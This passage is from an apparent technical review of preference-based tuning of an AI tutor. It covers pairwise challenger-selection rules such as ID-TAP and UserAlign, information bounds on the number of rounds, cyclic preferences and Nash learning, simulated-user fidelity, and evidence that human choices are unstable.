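Here Δ is the predicted utility lost by showing the challenger instead of the champion, and g is the information the system expects from the comparison. Suppose Δ is 0.2 and g is 0.01 for Tutor A, 0.5 and 0.1 for Tutor C, and 1.5 and 0.3 for Tutor D. The ratios Δ²/g are 4, 2.5 and 7.5, so C becomes the challenger because it has the lowest. Since the formula squares Δ, a challenger with twice the Δ must have four times the g to get the same ratio.

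To estimate g, the system fits a simple Bradley–Terry model and converts the candidates' strengths into shares π that add up to one. It then computes the entropy of these shares, −Σ π log π, which is high when no candidate stands out. For each possible challenger, the system refits the model twice, once as if the champion had won and once as if it had lost. The expected fall in entropy is g. With 400 personas, this takes 798 refits per round. A separate neural network predicts the utilities from the text of the request and the persona, so the best persona can change from one request to the next.

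The information term affects the choice less than the formula suggests. On a user's first request, all the personas that haven't yet appeared have the same g, because the Bradley–Terry model has no data to distinguish them. Among these, the rule picks the one with the highest predicted utility. On later requests, ID-TAP carries over results from similar earlier requests, which gives the personas different starting points.

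Mao and colleagues tested the rule on seven datasets, whose tasks included writing headlines, product reviews and Reddit posts in a particular person's style. Each simulated user had 400 personas, written from that person's records, and made ten choices for every request. The user was a language model that could see a held-out reference answer, usually the text the person had really written, and picked the candidate answer that better matched it. The same model then compared each method's final answer with one written without any tuning:

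| Method | Average win rate over the untuned answer |
| --- | --- |
| ID-TAP | 83.6% |
| Double Thompson sampling | 79.3% |
| APOHF's rule | 78.9% |
| PersonaAgent, which writes a persona without pairwise choices | 76.1% |

ID-TAP had the highest win rate on six of the seven datasets, but two of those datasets account for more than half of its average lead over Double Thompson sampling. When GPT-4o made the choices and another model judged the results, the lead on headlines was only one percentage point. The simulated user also had an unusually definite taste, since it could check each answer against a finished text, which a real student would not have. The student would also have to make ten comparisons for every question. Mao and colleagues leave tests with real users to future work.

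They also ran simpler versions of the method, scoring the answers by their word overlap with the reference. The scores are relative to the best method on each request:

| How the pair was chosen | Product reviews | Reddit posts | Conversations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two random personas | 0.615 | 0.516 | 0.507 |
| Champion and random challenger | 0.778 | 0.644 | 0.618 |
| ID-TAP | 0.783 | 0.664 | 0.629 |

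Nearly all of the improvement over random pairs came from keeping the champion. The formula for choosing the challenger added at most 0.02, probably because a persona drawn at random from 399 is almost always new. ID-TAP's challengers were new in 72% to 95% of rounds, depending on the dataset, compared with 24% to 67% for the other two rules. With hundreds of candidates and only ten rounds, avoiding repeats may matter more than weighing information precisely.

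However, these scores are hard to interpret because the simulated user appears to have chosen almost at random. Under Mao and colleagues' formula for their overlap-based user, an answer with an overlap of 0.3 beats one with 0.2 only 52.5% of the time. The average overlap was about 0.2, so most differences must have been small. Ten such choices contain almost no information, so the large gain from keeping the champion is surprising.

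### Pairs that people can answer

ID-TAP's ratio is close to zero for any challenger the system predicts to be almost as good as the champion, even if the comparison would provide little information. The user may then have to choose between two answers she can hardly tell apart.

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a household robot that has to learn how fast its owner wants it to reach for a plate. If any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely, a correct choice between 4.9 and 5.1 would rule out half the possibilities. But the owner can't see the difference between those two speeds, so she would be guessing.

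Their remedy is to subtract the user's own uncertainty from the system's:

information = H(choice as the system predicts it) − average H(choice given the user's taste)

H is again entropy, here in bits, so it is 1 for an even split and 0 for a certain outcome. For 4.9 against 5.1, both terms are close to 1 and the information is close to zero. For 2 against 8, the system may be just as unsure what she will pick, but she would pick her preferred speed perhaps 95% of the time. The second term is then 0.29, which leaves 0.71 bits. In the tutoring example, explanations of 50 and 200 words would make a better pair than explanations of 100 and 105.

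González and colleagues point out that if two candidates are equally good, the outcome of comparing them stays uncertain however often the user does it. A rule that picks the least predictable comparison can therefore keep picking the same pair. They instead measure uncertainty about the win probability, and this uncertainty falls as the user makes more comparisons. If the aim is only to show good candidates, repeatedly comparing two equally good top candidates does little harm beyond wasting the user's effort.

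Bıyık and colleagues compared their information-based rule with volume removal, a popular rule designed to eliminate as many possible tastes as it can. They proved that volume removal gives its highest score to a pair of identical options. Fifteen people answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated throwing robot, and 12 did so about a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule in mixed order. Participants found the information-based questions easier on all three tasks, and in the two simulations they preferred the behaviour learned from those questions. In separate tests with simulated users, adding an "about equal" option reduced wrong answers. The human participants had first ranked the features by importance to make their choices more consistent, which someone trying out tutors is unlikely to do.

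Pairs can also be too different. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that a comparison is most informative when the candidates' features differ greatly but the outcome is not nearly certain. For a single quality in the Bradley–Terry model, the information about its weight is proportional to p(1 − p)d², where d is the difference in that quality and p is the chance of picking the first candidate. If the true weight is 1, this gives 0.01 for a difference of 0.2, 0.42 for a difference of 2 and 0.28 for a difference of 4. The most informative difference is about 2.4, where the user finds the choice fairly easy and makes the same one 92% of the time.

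Candidates that differ greatly in one quality often differ in others too, which brings back the problem of preference attribution. Bıyık and colleagues offer an optional penalty that is smallest when the candidates differ much more in one feature than in any other. A system that writes personas can apply the same idea by changing one instruction at a time, such as showing the same tutor with and without an opening question.

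A wide gap in utility makes a choice easy, but it also means that one of the answers is poor. Whether such a pair is worth the user's time depends partly on how the system uses her choice. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared selection rules for collecting training data for direct preference optimisation, which changes the model's weights. Random pairs raised the average score on four benchmarks by 0.046, while Double Thompson sampling raised it by only 0.023. A reversed version, which pairs the best answer in one draw with the worst in another, raised it by 0.127. Melikidze and colleagues explain that ordinary Double Thompson sampling paired strong answers with each other, which left too little contrast to learn from.

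That experiment used about 60,000 requests and a language model's ratings of general quality, so its result may not carry over to a few dozen choices by one person. If it does, a system that retrains its weights would have to keep showing the student answers it predicts she will dislike. A system that only selects among personas could show her two good answers in most rounds.

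## How many rounds it takes and where the process ends

A choice between two answers gives the system at most one bit of information, however well it picks the pairs. Even an error-free choice can at best rule out half of the remaining candidates. Finding one of 20 candidates therefore takes at least log₂(20), or about 4.3, error-free choices, which in practice means five rounds.

Mistakes raise the floor. If the user gives the right answer with probability p, each choice provides at most

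1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At p = 0.9, H is 0.47, so each choice provides 0.53 bits and the minimum is 4.3/0.53, or about 8 choices. At p = 0.75, H is 0.81, so each choice provides only 0.19 bits and the minimum rises to about 23.

The system can get by with fewer choices if it knows something in advance, or if the user will accept a candidate that is merely close to the best. Suppose earlier users' choices make one candidate the favourite with probability 50%, while the other 19 share the rest equally. The system then lacks 3.1 bits instead of 4.3. If any of the five best candidates will do, it needs only log₂(20/5), or 2 bits. The minimum numbers of choices are then:

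| Aim | Always right | Right 90% of the time | Right 75% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The best of 20, nothing known in advance | 4.3 | 8.1 | 22.9 |
| The best of 20, with a 50% favourite | 3.1 | 5.9 | 16.6 |
| Any of the best five of 20 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 10.6 |

Real systems need more rounds, because a pair seldom splits the remaining possibilities evenly. If 20 candidates have nothing in common, a choice between two of them gives no information about the other 18. Every candidate except the best then has to lose at least once, which takes 19 comparisons even if the user never makes a mistake.

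### More qualities, more choices

An optician can find the right lenses among millions of possible prescriptions by asking "better or worse?" a few times. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, use this example to show how much it helps to know how the options are related. Suppose 20 tutors differ only in the length of their answers, and the student prefers whichever is closer to her ideal length. If the tutors are ordered by answer length, comparing the tenth with the eleventh shows which half contains her favourite. Repeating this within the remaining group finds her favourite in at most five comparisons.

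This works less well when the tutors differ in several independent ways. Jamieson and Nowak place each candidate at a point in a space with one dimension per quality, and assume that the user prefers the candidate closer to her ideal point. They then count the rankings that such a user could have. For 20 candidates, their formula gives:

| Independent qualities | Possible rankings | Minimum error-free choices to find the ranking |
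| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 191 | 8 |
| 2 | 17,006 | 15 |
| 3 | 937,556 | 20 |
| 19 or more | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 62 |

For large pools, a full ranking takes at least about 2d log₂ n choices, where d is the number of qualities and n is the number of candidates. Doubling the qualities doubles this minimum, while doubling the pool adds only 2d choices. The student needs fewer because she only wants her favourite. But once there are 19 qualities, every ranking of 20 candidates is possible, and finding the favourite takes 19 choices again.

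Jamieson and Nowak also prove that a system that picks pairs at random has to ask about nearly all 190 to be sure of the ranking, while one that skips every pair whose outcome follows from earlier choices asks, on average, a number of questions proportional to d log n.

Some settings, such as temperature or the strength of a steering vector, can take any value in a range, so the process approaches the best value instead of narrowing down a list of candidates. *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (Jamieson, Nowak and Recht, 2012) studies this case, assuming that utility has a single smooth peak. If the user's choices become less reliable as the two candidates get closer, as they do in the Bradley–Terry model, no method can guarantee an expected shortfall in utility that shrinks faster than √(d/T), where T is the number of choices and d the number of settings. Halving the shortfall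 takes four times as many choices, and reaching the same shortfall with twice as many settings takes at least twice as many choices.

Their own method adjusts one setting at a time. Its guarantee is weaker, limiting the shortfall to roughly d·√(d/T) for d settings and T choices, so doubling the settings could require eight times as many choices. If people could compare two nearly identical candidates as reliably as two very different ones, the shortfall would instead fall exponentially with the number of choices. Most of the effort therefore goes into the last small improvements, when the user has to choose between answers she can barely tell apart. It makes sense to skip those rounds when tuning a tutor.

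### A rule for stopping

UserAlign, the system of Pădurean and colleagues, decides for itself when it has asked enough. It fits a linear model to its fixed pool of answers, with 64 features taken from the embedding of each text, and assumes a limit S on the overall size of the user's weights. It repeats these steps:

1. It finds the weights that best fit the choices so far.
2. It marks out a region of weights that are still possible. These are all the weights whose logistic loss is within a set margin of the best fit.
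3. The candidate with the highest utility under the best-fitting weights becomes the champion.
4. For every other candidate, the system looks through the region for the weights that would put that candidate furthest ahead of the champion. The candidate with the largest possible lead becomes the challenger.
5. If even this lead is no more than a threshold ε, the system stops and returns the champion. Otherwise, the user chooses between the two.

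The Bradley–Terry formula converts ε into a win rate. If the system stops at ε = 0.5 and its region is right, the user would choose the best candidate in the pool over the returned one at most 62% of the time.

Pădurean and colleagues prove that the returned answer is within ε of the best in the pool with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a risk of error that the designer sets. The argument is short. With that probability, the region contains the user's true weights in every round. The best candidate's true lead over the champion then can't exceed the largest lead found anywhere in the region, and the system stops only when that is at most ε. A second theorem limits the number of choices. Apart from a logarithmic factor, it is at most proportional to

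K² · S² · κ · (d + log(1/δ)) / max(ε, Δ)²

Here K is the number of candidates, d is the number of features, Δ is the smallest difference in utility between two candidates, and κ is large when some choices are nearly certain.

The guarantee is of little practical use at this scale. In tests with simulated users, the version of UserAlign that it covers usually reached the experiment's limit of 199 choices without stopping, because the margin in step 2 is so large. With 64 features and the settings used in the tests, the margin starts above 600 and grows, while each choice can add at most about 3 to the loss of any set of weights. So no set of weights can leave the region in the first 400 choices, whatever the user picks.

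The practical version therefore treats every answer as error-free. Each choice removes all the weights that would have led to the opposite choice, so the region shrinks quickly. The theorem no longer applies, because one mistaken choice can permanently remove the true weights. Pădurean and colleagues defend the shortcut by arguing that people have clear and stable preferences during a short session on a single task. This is still a strong assumption. If a user picks the worse answer one time in ten, the best candidate will win ten comparisons in a row only 35% of the time.

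GPT-4o-mini played the users in the tests of the stopping rule, following short descriptions of a person. The win rates below are against the answer that the model gives without any tuning, at temperature zero:

| Threshold ε | Food advice, 20 texts | Game and design art, 40 images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 85% after 2 choices | 65% after 8 choices |
| 0.5 | 100% after 11 choices | 86% after 34 choices |
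| 0 | 99% after 19 choices | 95% after 49 choices |

With ε = 0, the system took 19 to 21 choices on the three sets of text questions, about as many as it would need if the 20 candidates had nothing in common. Jamieson and Nowak's geometry predicts this, since 64 features allow any ranking of 20 answers. The features help the system guess which unseen answers the user will like, but they can't prove a guess right. Accepting a good guess at ε = 0.5 saved about eight choices on food and did not lower the win rate.

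A larger pool barely slowed the system down. With 1,000 food answers, it reached a win rate of 87% after five choices and 97% after 20. It was finding an answer each user liked better than the default, not their favourite among the 1,000, since five choices between two answers can lead to at most 32 different results. Beating the default is much easier and is probably what matters to most users.

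### What 960 people chose

Pădurean and colleagues also tested UserAlign on 960 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, in one of the largest human studies of the loop. Each person worked on one question about food or one request for an image. Half played the part of a person described to them, and the other half followed their own tastes. UserAlign picked the pairs for half of the participants, and the others saw random pairs. After the last choice, each participant compared the untuned answer with three others, without knowing which was which: the system's final selection, the selection it would have made at the halfway point, and a candidate drawn at random from the pool.

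These are the win rates for people who followed their own tastes:

| How the system selected the answer | Food, 5 choices | Food, 10 choices | Images, 10 choices | Images, 20 choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random candidate, choices ignored | 43.8% | 43.8% | 42.3% | 42.3% |
| Learning from random pairs | 73.3% | 76.7% | 78.3% | 79.2% |
| UserAlign | 79.2% | 85.8% | 79.8% | 82.4% |

On food, UserAlign ended 42 points above a random candidate, and 35 of those points came from the first five choices. Asking about random pairs was enough to raise the win rate by 33 points, and choosing the pairs cleverly added another nine. With 120 people per group, a nine-point difference is on the edge of what chance could produce. On images, UserAlign led random pairs by three points after 20 choices, a difference chance could easily produce. A described person with definite tastes is easier to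 learn than a real one, and among people playing a part, UserAlign's lead was larger, at 11 points on food and 8.5 on images.

As in the test of PReF, nobody saw an answer tuned for somebody else, so part of the gain may not be personal.

The study also used an easy task. The food answers were mostly single sentences, such as a suggestion to make a vegetable risotto, and an average session took about seven and a half minutes. The student would have to read two explanations of a proof in each round. UserAlign also treats each question separately, so after ten choices the user has one good dinner suggestion and has to start again for breakfast. ID-TAP has much the same limitation, while the system in TutorDuel carries what it has learned from one question to the next.

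### Other ways to decide when to stop

Everyone in the human study made a fixed number of choices, so nobody has tested UserAlign's stopping rule on people. A system could instead stop once the champion has won several rounds in a row, but such a streak is weak evidence that the champion is better than the other candidates. If all the candidates are equally good, the winner of each round stays on, and every outcome is a coin toss, the chance that some candidate wins five in a row within 20 rounds is 46%. Stopping then does the user no harm, since she would be just as happy with any other candidate, but she might wrongly believe that the champion suits her best.

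The user can also decide when to stop, as participants could in the six-interface study. Only she knows how much of a burden another round would be. But she can't know what she hasn't been shown, so she may stop at the first tolerable tutor.

For a session of 10 or 20 rounds, a fixed limit with the option to stop early is probably as good as a more elaborate rule. A statistical rule that allows for mistakes needs more choices than most users will make, and one that ignores mistakes can end the session on a result that is less certain than it appears. The system's estimate of the largest possible gain is still worth showing to the user to help her decide whether to continue.

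### Choices that run in a circle

All these results assume that there is a best candidate to find. With three or more candidates, there may be none that beats all the others, even if the user never makes a mistake. Suppose the student ranks three tutors on three qualities:

| Quality | Best | Middle | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brevity | A | B | C |
| Warmth | B | C | A |
| Use of examples | C | A | B |

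If she always picks the tutor that is better on two of the three qualities, she picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. A loop that keeps each round's winner as champion will cycle through the three tutors for as long as she keeps choosing, and the tutor she ends up with depends on when she stops. The Bradley–Terry model can't represent her taste. Its best fit gives the three tutors equal utilities and predicts that she is equally likely to pick either tutor in a pair, although she always picks the same one.

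In such cases, a natural replacement for "the best candidate" comes from game theory. In the game, two players each secretly name a tutor, the student chooses between the two tutors, and the player who named her choice wins. If one player always names A, the other can always win by naming C. The only strategy that no opponent can beat is to name each tutor a third of the time. When both players do this, the game is at equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing strategy.

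A system that keeps training its assistant to beat the current version of itself is playing this game against itself. The mixture of candidates can only stop changing when no candidate would win more than half of its comparisons with the current mixture, because training would shift the mixture towards any candidate that did. So if the process converges, it converges to the equilibrium. In the ordinary case, where the user's choices follow a hidden score, the equilibrium is to show the highest-scoring candidate every time.

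When the preferences differ in strength, the tutor with the most decisive win may not be the one shown most often. Suppose the student picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 70% of the time and C over A 60% of the time. The equilibrium shows A 29% of the time, B 14% and C 57%. Against this mixture, each tutor wins exactly half of its comparisons. C appears most often because it is the only tutor that usually beats A. A is still included because it does much better against B than C does, winning 90% of the time compared with C's 30%.

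*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a training method for language models. The method replaces the reward model, which scores one answer at a time, with a preference model that takes two answers and predicts which one people would choose, and then trains the assistant towards the equilibrium. Simpler methods often guarantee only that the average of all past versions approaches the equilibrium, not that the latest version does. Munos and colleagues train each version against a blend of itself and the original model, and prove in a simplified setting that the latest version converges to an equilibrium that stays close to the original.

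*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses a scheme that is easier to run on large models. In each round, the model answers a set of requests, an automatic preference model compares the answers, and training makes the answers that win most often more likely. The paper proves that an idealised version of the scheme approaches the equilibrium. In tests, the trained models' win rates against GPT-4-Turbo rose by more than 11 percentage points. The tests used 60,000 requests and no human choices, so they have little bearing on how a loop with one user would behave.

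The process may not converge in practice. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that simple self-play may be unstable and adds a correction that stabilises it. *S-SPPO* (2026) reports that self-play can become unstable when the judge confidently prefers one of two answers that mean practically the same thing. A tie button guards against the same problem by letting a student who compares two nearly identical tutors avoid picking a winner.

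It isn't clear how often any of this matters for one person. The best-supported cause of circles is disagreement within a group. Munos and colleagues point out that pooled preferences can be circular even if every individual's are consistent. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, with three or more people and under a simple model of random preferences, a circle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. For individuals, Wu, Sun and colleagues cite the psychologist Amos Tversky's 1969 observation that people's decisions can be inconsistent when several factors influence them, but Munos and colleagues treat the matter as unsettled.

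A few choices also can't show whether a particular user's tastes are circular. If the student likes three tutors equally and chooses at random, her three choices form a circle one time in four. The system should therefore show her the same pairs again before treating a circle as part of her taste. If the circle is real, a tutor who switches manner at random from one question to the next would be a mathematical solution, but the student probably wouldn't like it. Asking her which of the three qualities matters most would be more useful, since a clear answer breaks the circle.

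### Where the process can come to rest

At some point the champion stops losing. The student can't tell from this whether she has found the best candidate in the pool, a tutor that small changes can't improve, or the tutor that best meets her criteria.

The guarantees for fixed pools, such as UserAlign's, cover only the best candidate in the pool, so they do nothing about the coverage limit.

A system that makes each challenger by slightly changing the champion isn't limited to a fixed pool, but it can get stuck. Suppose the student's utilities for four tutors are:

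| | No opening question | Opening question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brief explanation | 1 | 0.5 |
| Long explanation | 0 | 2 |

The system starts with the brief tutor that asks no question. Adding only a question or only longer explanations makes this tutor worse, so it remains the champion in every round. The long tutor that opens with a question is the best of the four, but reaching it takes two changes at once. The first tutor is a local optimum, better than all its neighbours but not the best overall. Jamieson and colleagues' guarantee for adjusting one setting at a time doesn't cover this case, because it requires utility to have a single peak. A simple precaution is to make an occasional challenger very different from the champion, or to run the process again from another starting point, though both use up rounds.

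Even the best possible candidate, judged by the student's choices, meets her criteria only if those choices reflect them. Convergence theorems don't guarantee that they do, because the theorems take the choices as given. If her criteria change along the way, there may be no fixed point to converge to.

### How well simulated users match people

Most of the evidence on how quickly tuning works comes from simulated users. Language models made the choices in the main tests of T-POP, ID-TAP and TutorDuel, and in the tests of UserAlign's stopping rule. If simulated users are more consistent than people, or easier to please, the resulting numbers of rounds will be too low for real users.

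In UserAlign, simulated and real users answered the same kinds of questions, so their results can be compared directly. After ten random pairs on food, the selected answer had a win rate of 89% with simulated users, 78% with people playing a part and 77% with people following their own tastes. There was no such gap on images, where the win rates for the same three groups were 77%, 82% and 79% after 20 random pairs.

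Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) made a much more thorough comparison in *PRISM-X*. They invited 530 participants in the PRISM study back after two years. Each talked to four models without knowing which was which and ranked them. The first was an ordinary Llama model, and the second had further training on all PRISM participants' preferences. The third added a component trained on the participant's own earlier ratings, and the fourth received a description of the participant in its system prompt. GPT-4o then played each participant, using that person's demographic details and statements about their values and the AI behaviour they wanted.

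Averaged over everyone, the simulated rankings were excellent. The estimated strengths of the four models had a correlation of 0.98 or 0.99 with those from the human rankings. For individuals, the results were far worse:

| Source of the prediction | How often it named the person's favourite of four |
| --- | --- |
| Chance | 25% |
| Simulated user, after its own conversations | 32.3% |
| Simulated user, after reading the person's conversations | 40.1% |
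| The person's own numerical ratings | 68.8% |

Simulated users can therefore show that one method works better than another for people in general, but still predict one person's tastes poorly. They can also get the average preference wrong on the comparison that matters most for personal tuning. People slightly preferred the model with the personal component to the one trained only on pooled preferences, but simulated users who read the human conversations preferred the pooled model.

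The last row of the table also suggests that people don't give the error-free feedback that UserAlign's shortcut assumes. When participants rated and ranked the same four conversations minutes apart, their favourites matched only about two-thirds of the time, though choosing among four similar models is harder than choosing between two answers.

The order in which the models were listed affected simulated users much more than people. After their own conversations, simulated users ranked the first model listed best in 45% of trials and the last one best in 7%. People ranked the model in any given position best in between 23% and 29% of trials. Kirk and colleagues note that they tested a simple and widely used way of simulating people, and that newer methods train the simulator on real behaviour.

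Other comparisons have also found that simulated users differ from real ones. Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), in *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, used 29 real tests of design preferences with 2,073 participants. They found systematic differences between simulated and real preferences, which persisted when they varied the model's reasoning and the description of the user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people using an AI agent to complete tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, showed too little frustration and gave more positive feedback than the real ones. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States and found that simulation overestimated agents' success on moderately difficult tasks but underestimated it on the hardest ones.

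Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, looked at round-by-round progress in a system that summarised articles for a particular audience and tried to learn from the user's edits to each summary. With GPT-4o as the user, two learning methods beat an untuned system after a single round and then stopped improving. With 30 people as users, showing the system earlier edits brought no significant improvement over ten rounds. Keeping a written list of preferences did bring improvement, but only eight people used that method, and all of them seemed to be only deleting sentences by then. Gröner and Chiou suspect fatigue, which would make the summaries seem to need less editing because the users had stopped trying.

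## Whether users have stable criteria to find

Every estimate of how many rounds tuning takes assumes that the student has a taste before the first question and keeps it until the last. The Bradley–Terry formula allows for her sometimes picking the tutor she likes less, but it treats her utilities for the two tutors as the same however the system asks about them. UserAlign's practical version also assumes that she always picks the one she prefers.

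Many psychologists doubt that people have such a taste before they are asked. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence for a rival view, which Paul Slovic called "the construction of preference". On this view, the student builds a judgment from whatever seems relevant when the system asks, such as the length of the two answers or tomorrow's exam, since she has no complete ranking of tutors to consult.

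In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found an early sign that people may not have stable criteria. People chose one option over another, yet put a higher value on the option they had rejected. If the student does this with two tutors, no single set of utilities explains both answers, and the system's result depends on whether it asked the student to choose between the tutors or to put a value on each.

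If a user's taste is fixed and her slips are independent, the slips cancel out as she makes more choices. If she constructs her preferences as she chooses, more choices in the same situation can repeat the same error. Suppose she picks the brief tutor 90% of the time on the night before an exam, but only 30% of the time when she is curious about a topic. Ten rounds that night will lead the system to estimate that she likes brevity, and ten more will strengthen that estimate, even though she usually picks the other tutor when she is curious.

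A constructed preference still carries some information. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth learning. They distinguish this from a non-attitude, an answer from someone who has no opinion but wants to cooperate or avoid looking ignorant. The Bradley–Terry formula models both as noise.

### Choices that people fail to recognise

In a 2005 experiment, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters secretly handed them the other photograph. The participants noticed only 13% of the swaps, and many gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

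Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people notice when their choice between two AI answers is swapped. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the answer they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked for their reasons. The answer they had chosen was no longer visible. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected, and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four.

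| What the participant wrote | Share of swaps |
| --- | --- |
| An objection to the swap | 9% |
| Reasons that fit the answer they had chosen | 34.5% |
| Reasons that fit the answer they had rejected | 21% |
| Reasons too vague to match either | 35.5% |

A participant who failed to notice a swap may still have had a preference. They could have forgotten the wording of the answer they preferred within a minute and trusted the page to show their real choice. About a third gave reasons that fit their original choice, which suggests that those choices had a basis and that participants remembered some of it. The participants were also judging answers to other people's questions. Showing them the same pairs again would have tested their preferences more directly, but Wu leaves that to future work.

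The study is stronger evidence against relying on the reasons people give afterwards. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer for being "specific and accurate", although it called Lucifer a planet. A tuning system that asks the student why she picked Tutor B may get a reason she made up on the spot. Telling her what she chose could also influence her. Wu cites an experiment in which people's swapped choices of faces carried over into later ones.

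### What unreliable choices do to a reward model

Wu also measured how much damage wrong choices do. Wu took 160,800 pairwise choices from a public dataset, reversed a random share of them, trained reward models on the result and tested the models on fresh pairs. For a model with 86 million weights, the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers fell by half when 16.3% of the choices were reversed, while for a model with 2 billion weights it took 32.6%.

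Accuracy, the share of new pairs in which the model scored the chosen answer higher, fell only slightly, by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of choices reversed and by 4.5 points with 30%. A developer who checked only accuracy would probably miss the problem.

The Bradley–Terry formula explains why the two measures come apart. If a user picks A with probability p and someone reverses a random share s of her choices, A appears to win with probability

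p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s

In a logistic choice model, a user whose utility for A is 1 higher than for B chooses A 73% of the time. If 20% of the choices are reversed, A wins 64% of the time, which corresponds to an apparent gap of 0.57. If 30% are reversed, the figures are 59% and 0.37. The apparent gap shrinks as more choices are reversed, but A stays ahead as long as fewer than half are.

That is reassuring for a developer with 160,800 choices, but a student who makes ten can't count on errors averaging out. If each of her choices has a 16.3% chance of being wrong, she has only a 17% chance of getting all ten right. Errors concentrated on close choices do more damage than random ones. When Wu reversed the 30% of choices that a model found hardest to decide, the signal almost disappeared, while reversing the easiest 30% left it largely intact. A champion and challenger loop produces more close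 pairs as it continues.

Experiments that swap answers don't show how many ordinary choices are wrong, since nobody tampers with the answers in normal use. Measuring how many are wrong requires asking people the same question twice.

### Asking the same question again

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) comes closest to the tutoring example. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Ten of them came back three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time: 74% when they had originally called it much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. Some mismatches may have been ties rather than reversals, because participants could also choose "about the same". With so few people, the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower.

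If a user shown the same pair twice picks her usual favourite with probability p each time, her two choices match with probability p² + (1 − p)². If they match 68% of the time, p is 80%. Each choice then provides at most 0.28 bits of information, so finding the best of 20 candidates takes at least 16 choices, compared with five for a user whose choices never vary.

A much larger study found similar figures for its hardest questions. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. Six pairs came up twice in each of three to five sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. If someone does so 20% of the time, two of their answers to the same pair will match 68% of the time.

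Careless clicking doesn't explain all of this. People changed their answers more often on pairs with more trade-offs and when they weighed more features of the patients. Those who took longer to decide were, if anything, less consistent. Instability also limits how well a system can learn. Personal models had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable.

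Ratings can vary much more than this. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for PRISM participants who had rated exactly the same exchange more than once. One had typed "Hello" and rated the same standard greeting 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. They class this as a non-attitude, since a greeting gives people almost nothing to judge. Another participant gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. They class this as a constructed preference. A tuning system can avoid cases like the greeting by showing the student only questions where the answer matters to her.

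Language models are steadier than people. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models changed about 14% of their verdicts when they judged the same pair repeatedly, but only about 5% on a typical question. This is another reason to expect experiments with simulated users to understate how many rounds people need.

### What else the user has seen

A third option can change which of two others people prefer. Suppose Tutor B is brief, Tutor D is thorough, and a new tutor is wordier and less thorough than B but still briefer than D. Consumer researchers have found that adding such a decoy can switch people's preference from D to B, which they call the attraction effect. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) shows how this could happen if people rank the options on each quality separately and then combine the ranks. The decoy pushes D from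 second to third on brevity, while B stays second on thoroughness but is no longer last.

Showing only two answers keeps decoys off the screen, which is an advantage over longer lists. But the student may still remember the last pair and compare the new answers with it. Studies of ratings suggest that such comparisons matter. An annotator for the *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reported giving texts lower subjectivity scores after a run of highly subjective ones, and according to *SAM Audio* (2025), evaluators marked an audio clip down when it appeared beside a better one. A shift that lowers both marks equally leaves a pairwise choice unchanged. However, two very long answers in one round could change the student's choice in the next by making her pay more attention to length, though neither study tested this.

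Simulated users are a poor substitute for such a test. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) found that an option added to an AI system's choices took support from the answer it resembled, which is the opposite of the attraction effect.

People's choices can also shift when only the wording of the question changes, as *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) found. The student might answer "Which do you prefer?" and "Which would help you more in the exam?" differently, so a designer has to decide which of these preferences the system should learn.

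If a user's attention moves from one quality to another between pairs, there may be no hidden score to learn. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if she picks response B over A 73% of the time and C over B 73% of the time, she must pick C over A 88% of the time. If she picks C only 60% of the time, perhaps because the difference in length stands out when A and C appear together, no set of scores fits all three results. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that equal attention to every pair only rescales the scores, while uneven attention generally makes it impossible to fit her choices with a single score for each response.

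### Criteria that emerge from comparing

The student may also start without a criterion and form one by looking at answers. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, called this criteria drift. They watched nine developers use a tool for checking a language model's work. For most of the developers, the model's task was to extract names from 100 tweets. The developers graded outputs as good or bad and chose the criteria for automatic checks. They discovered the criteria they needed for grading as they graded.

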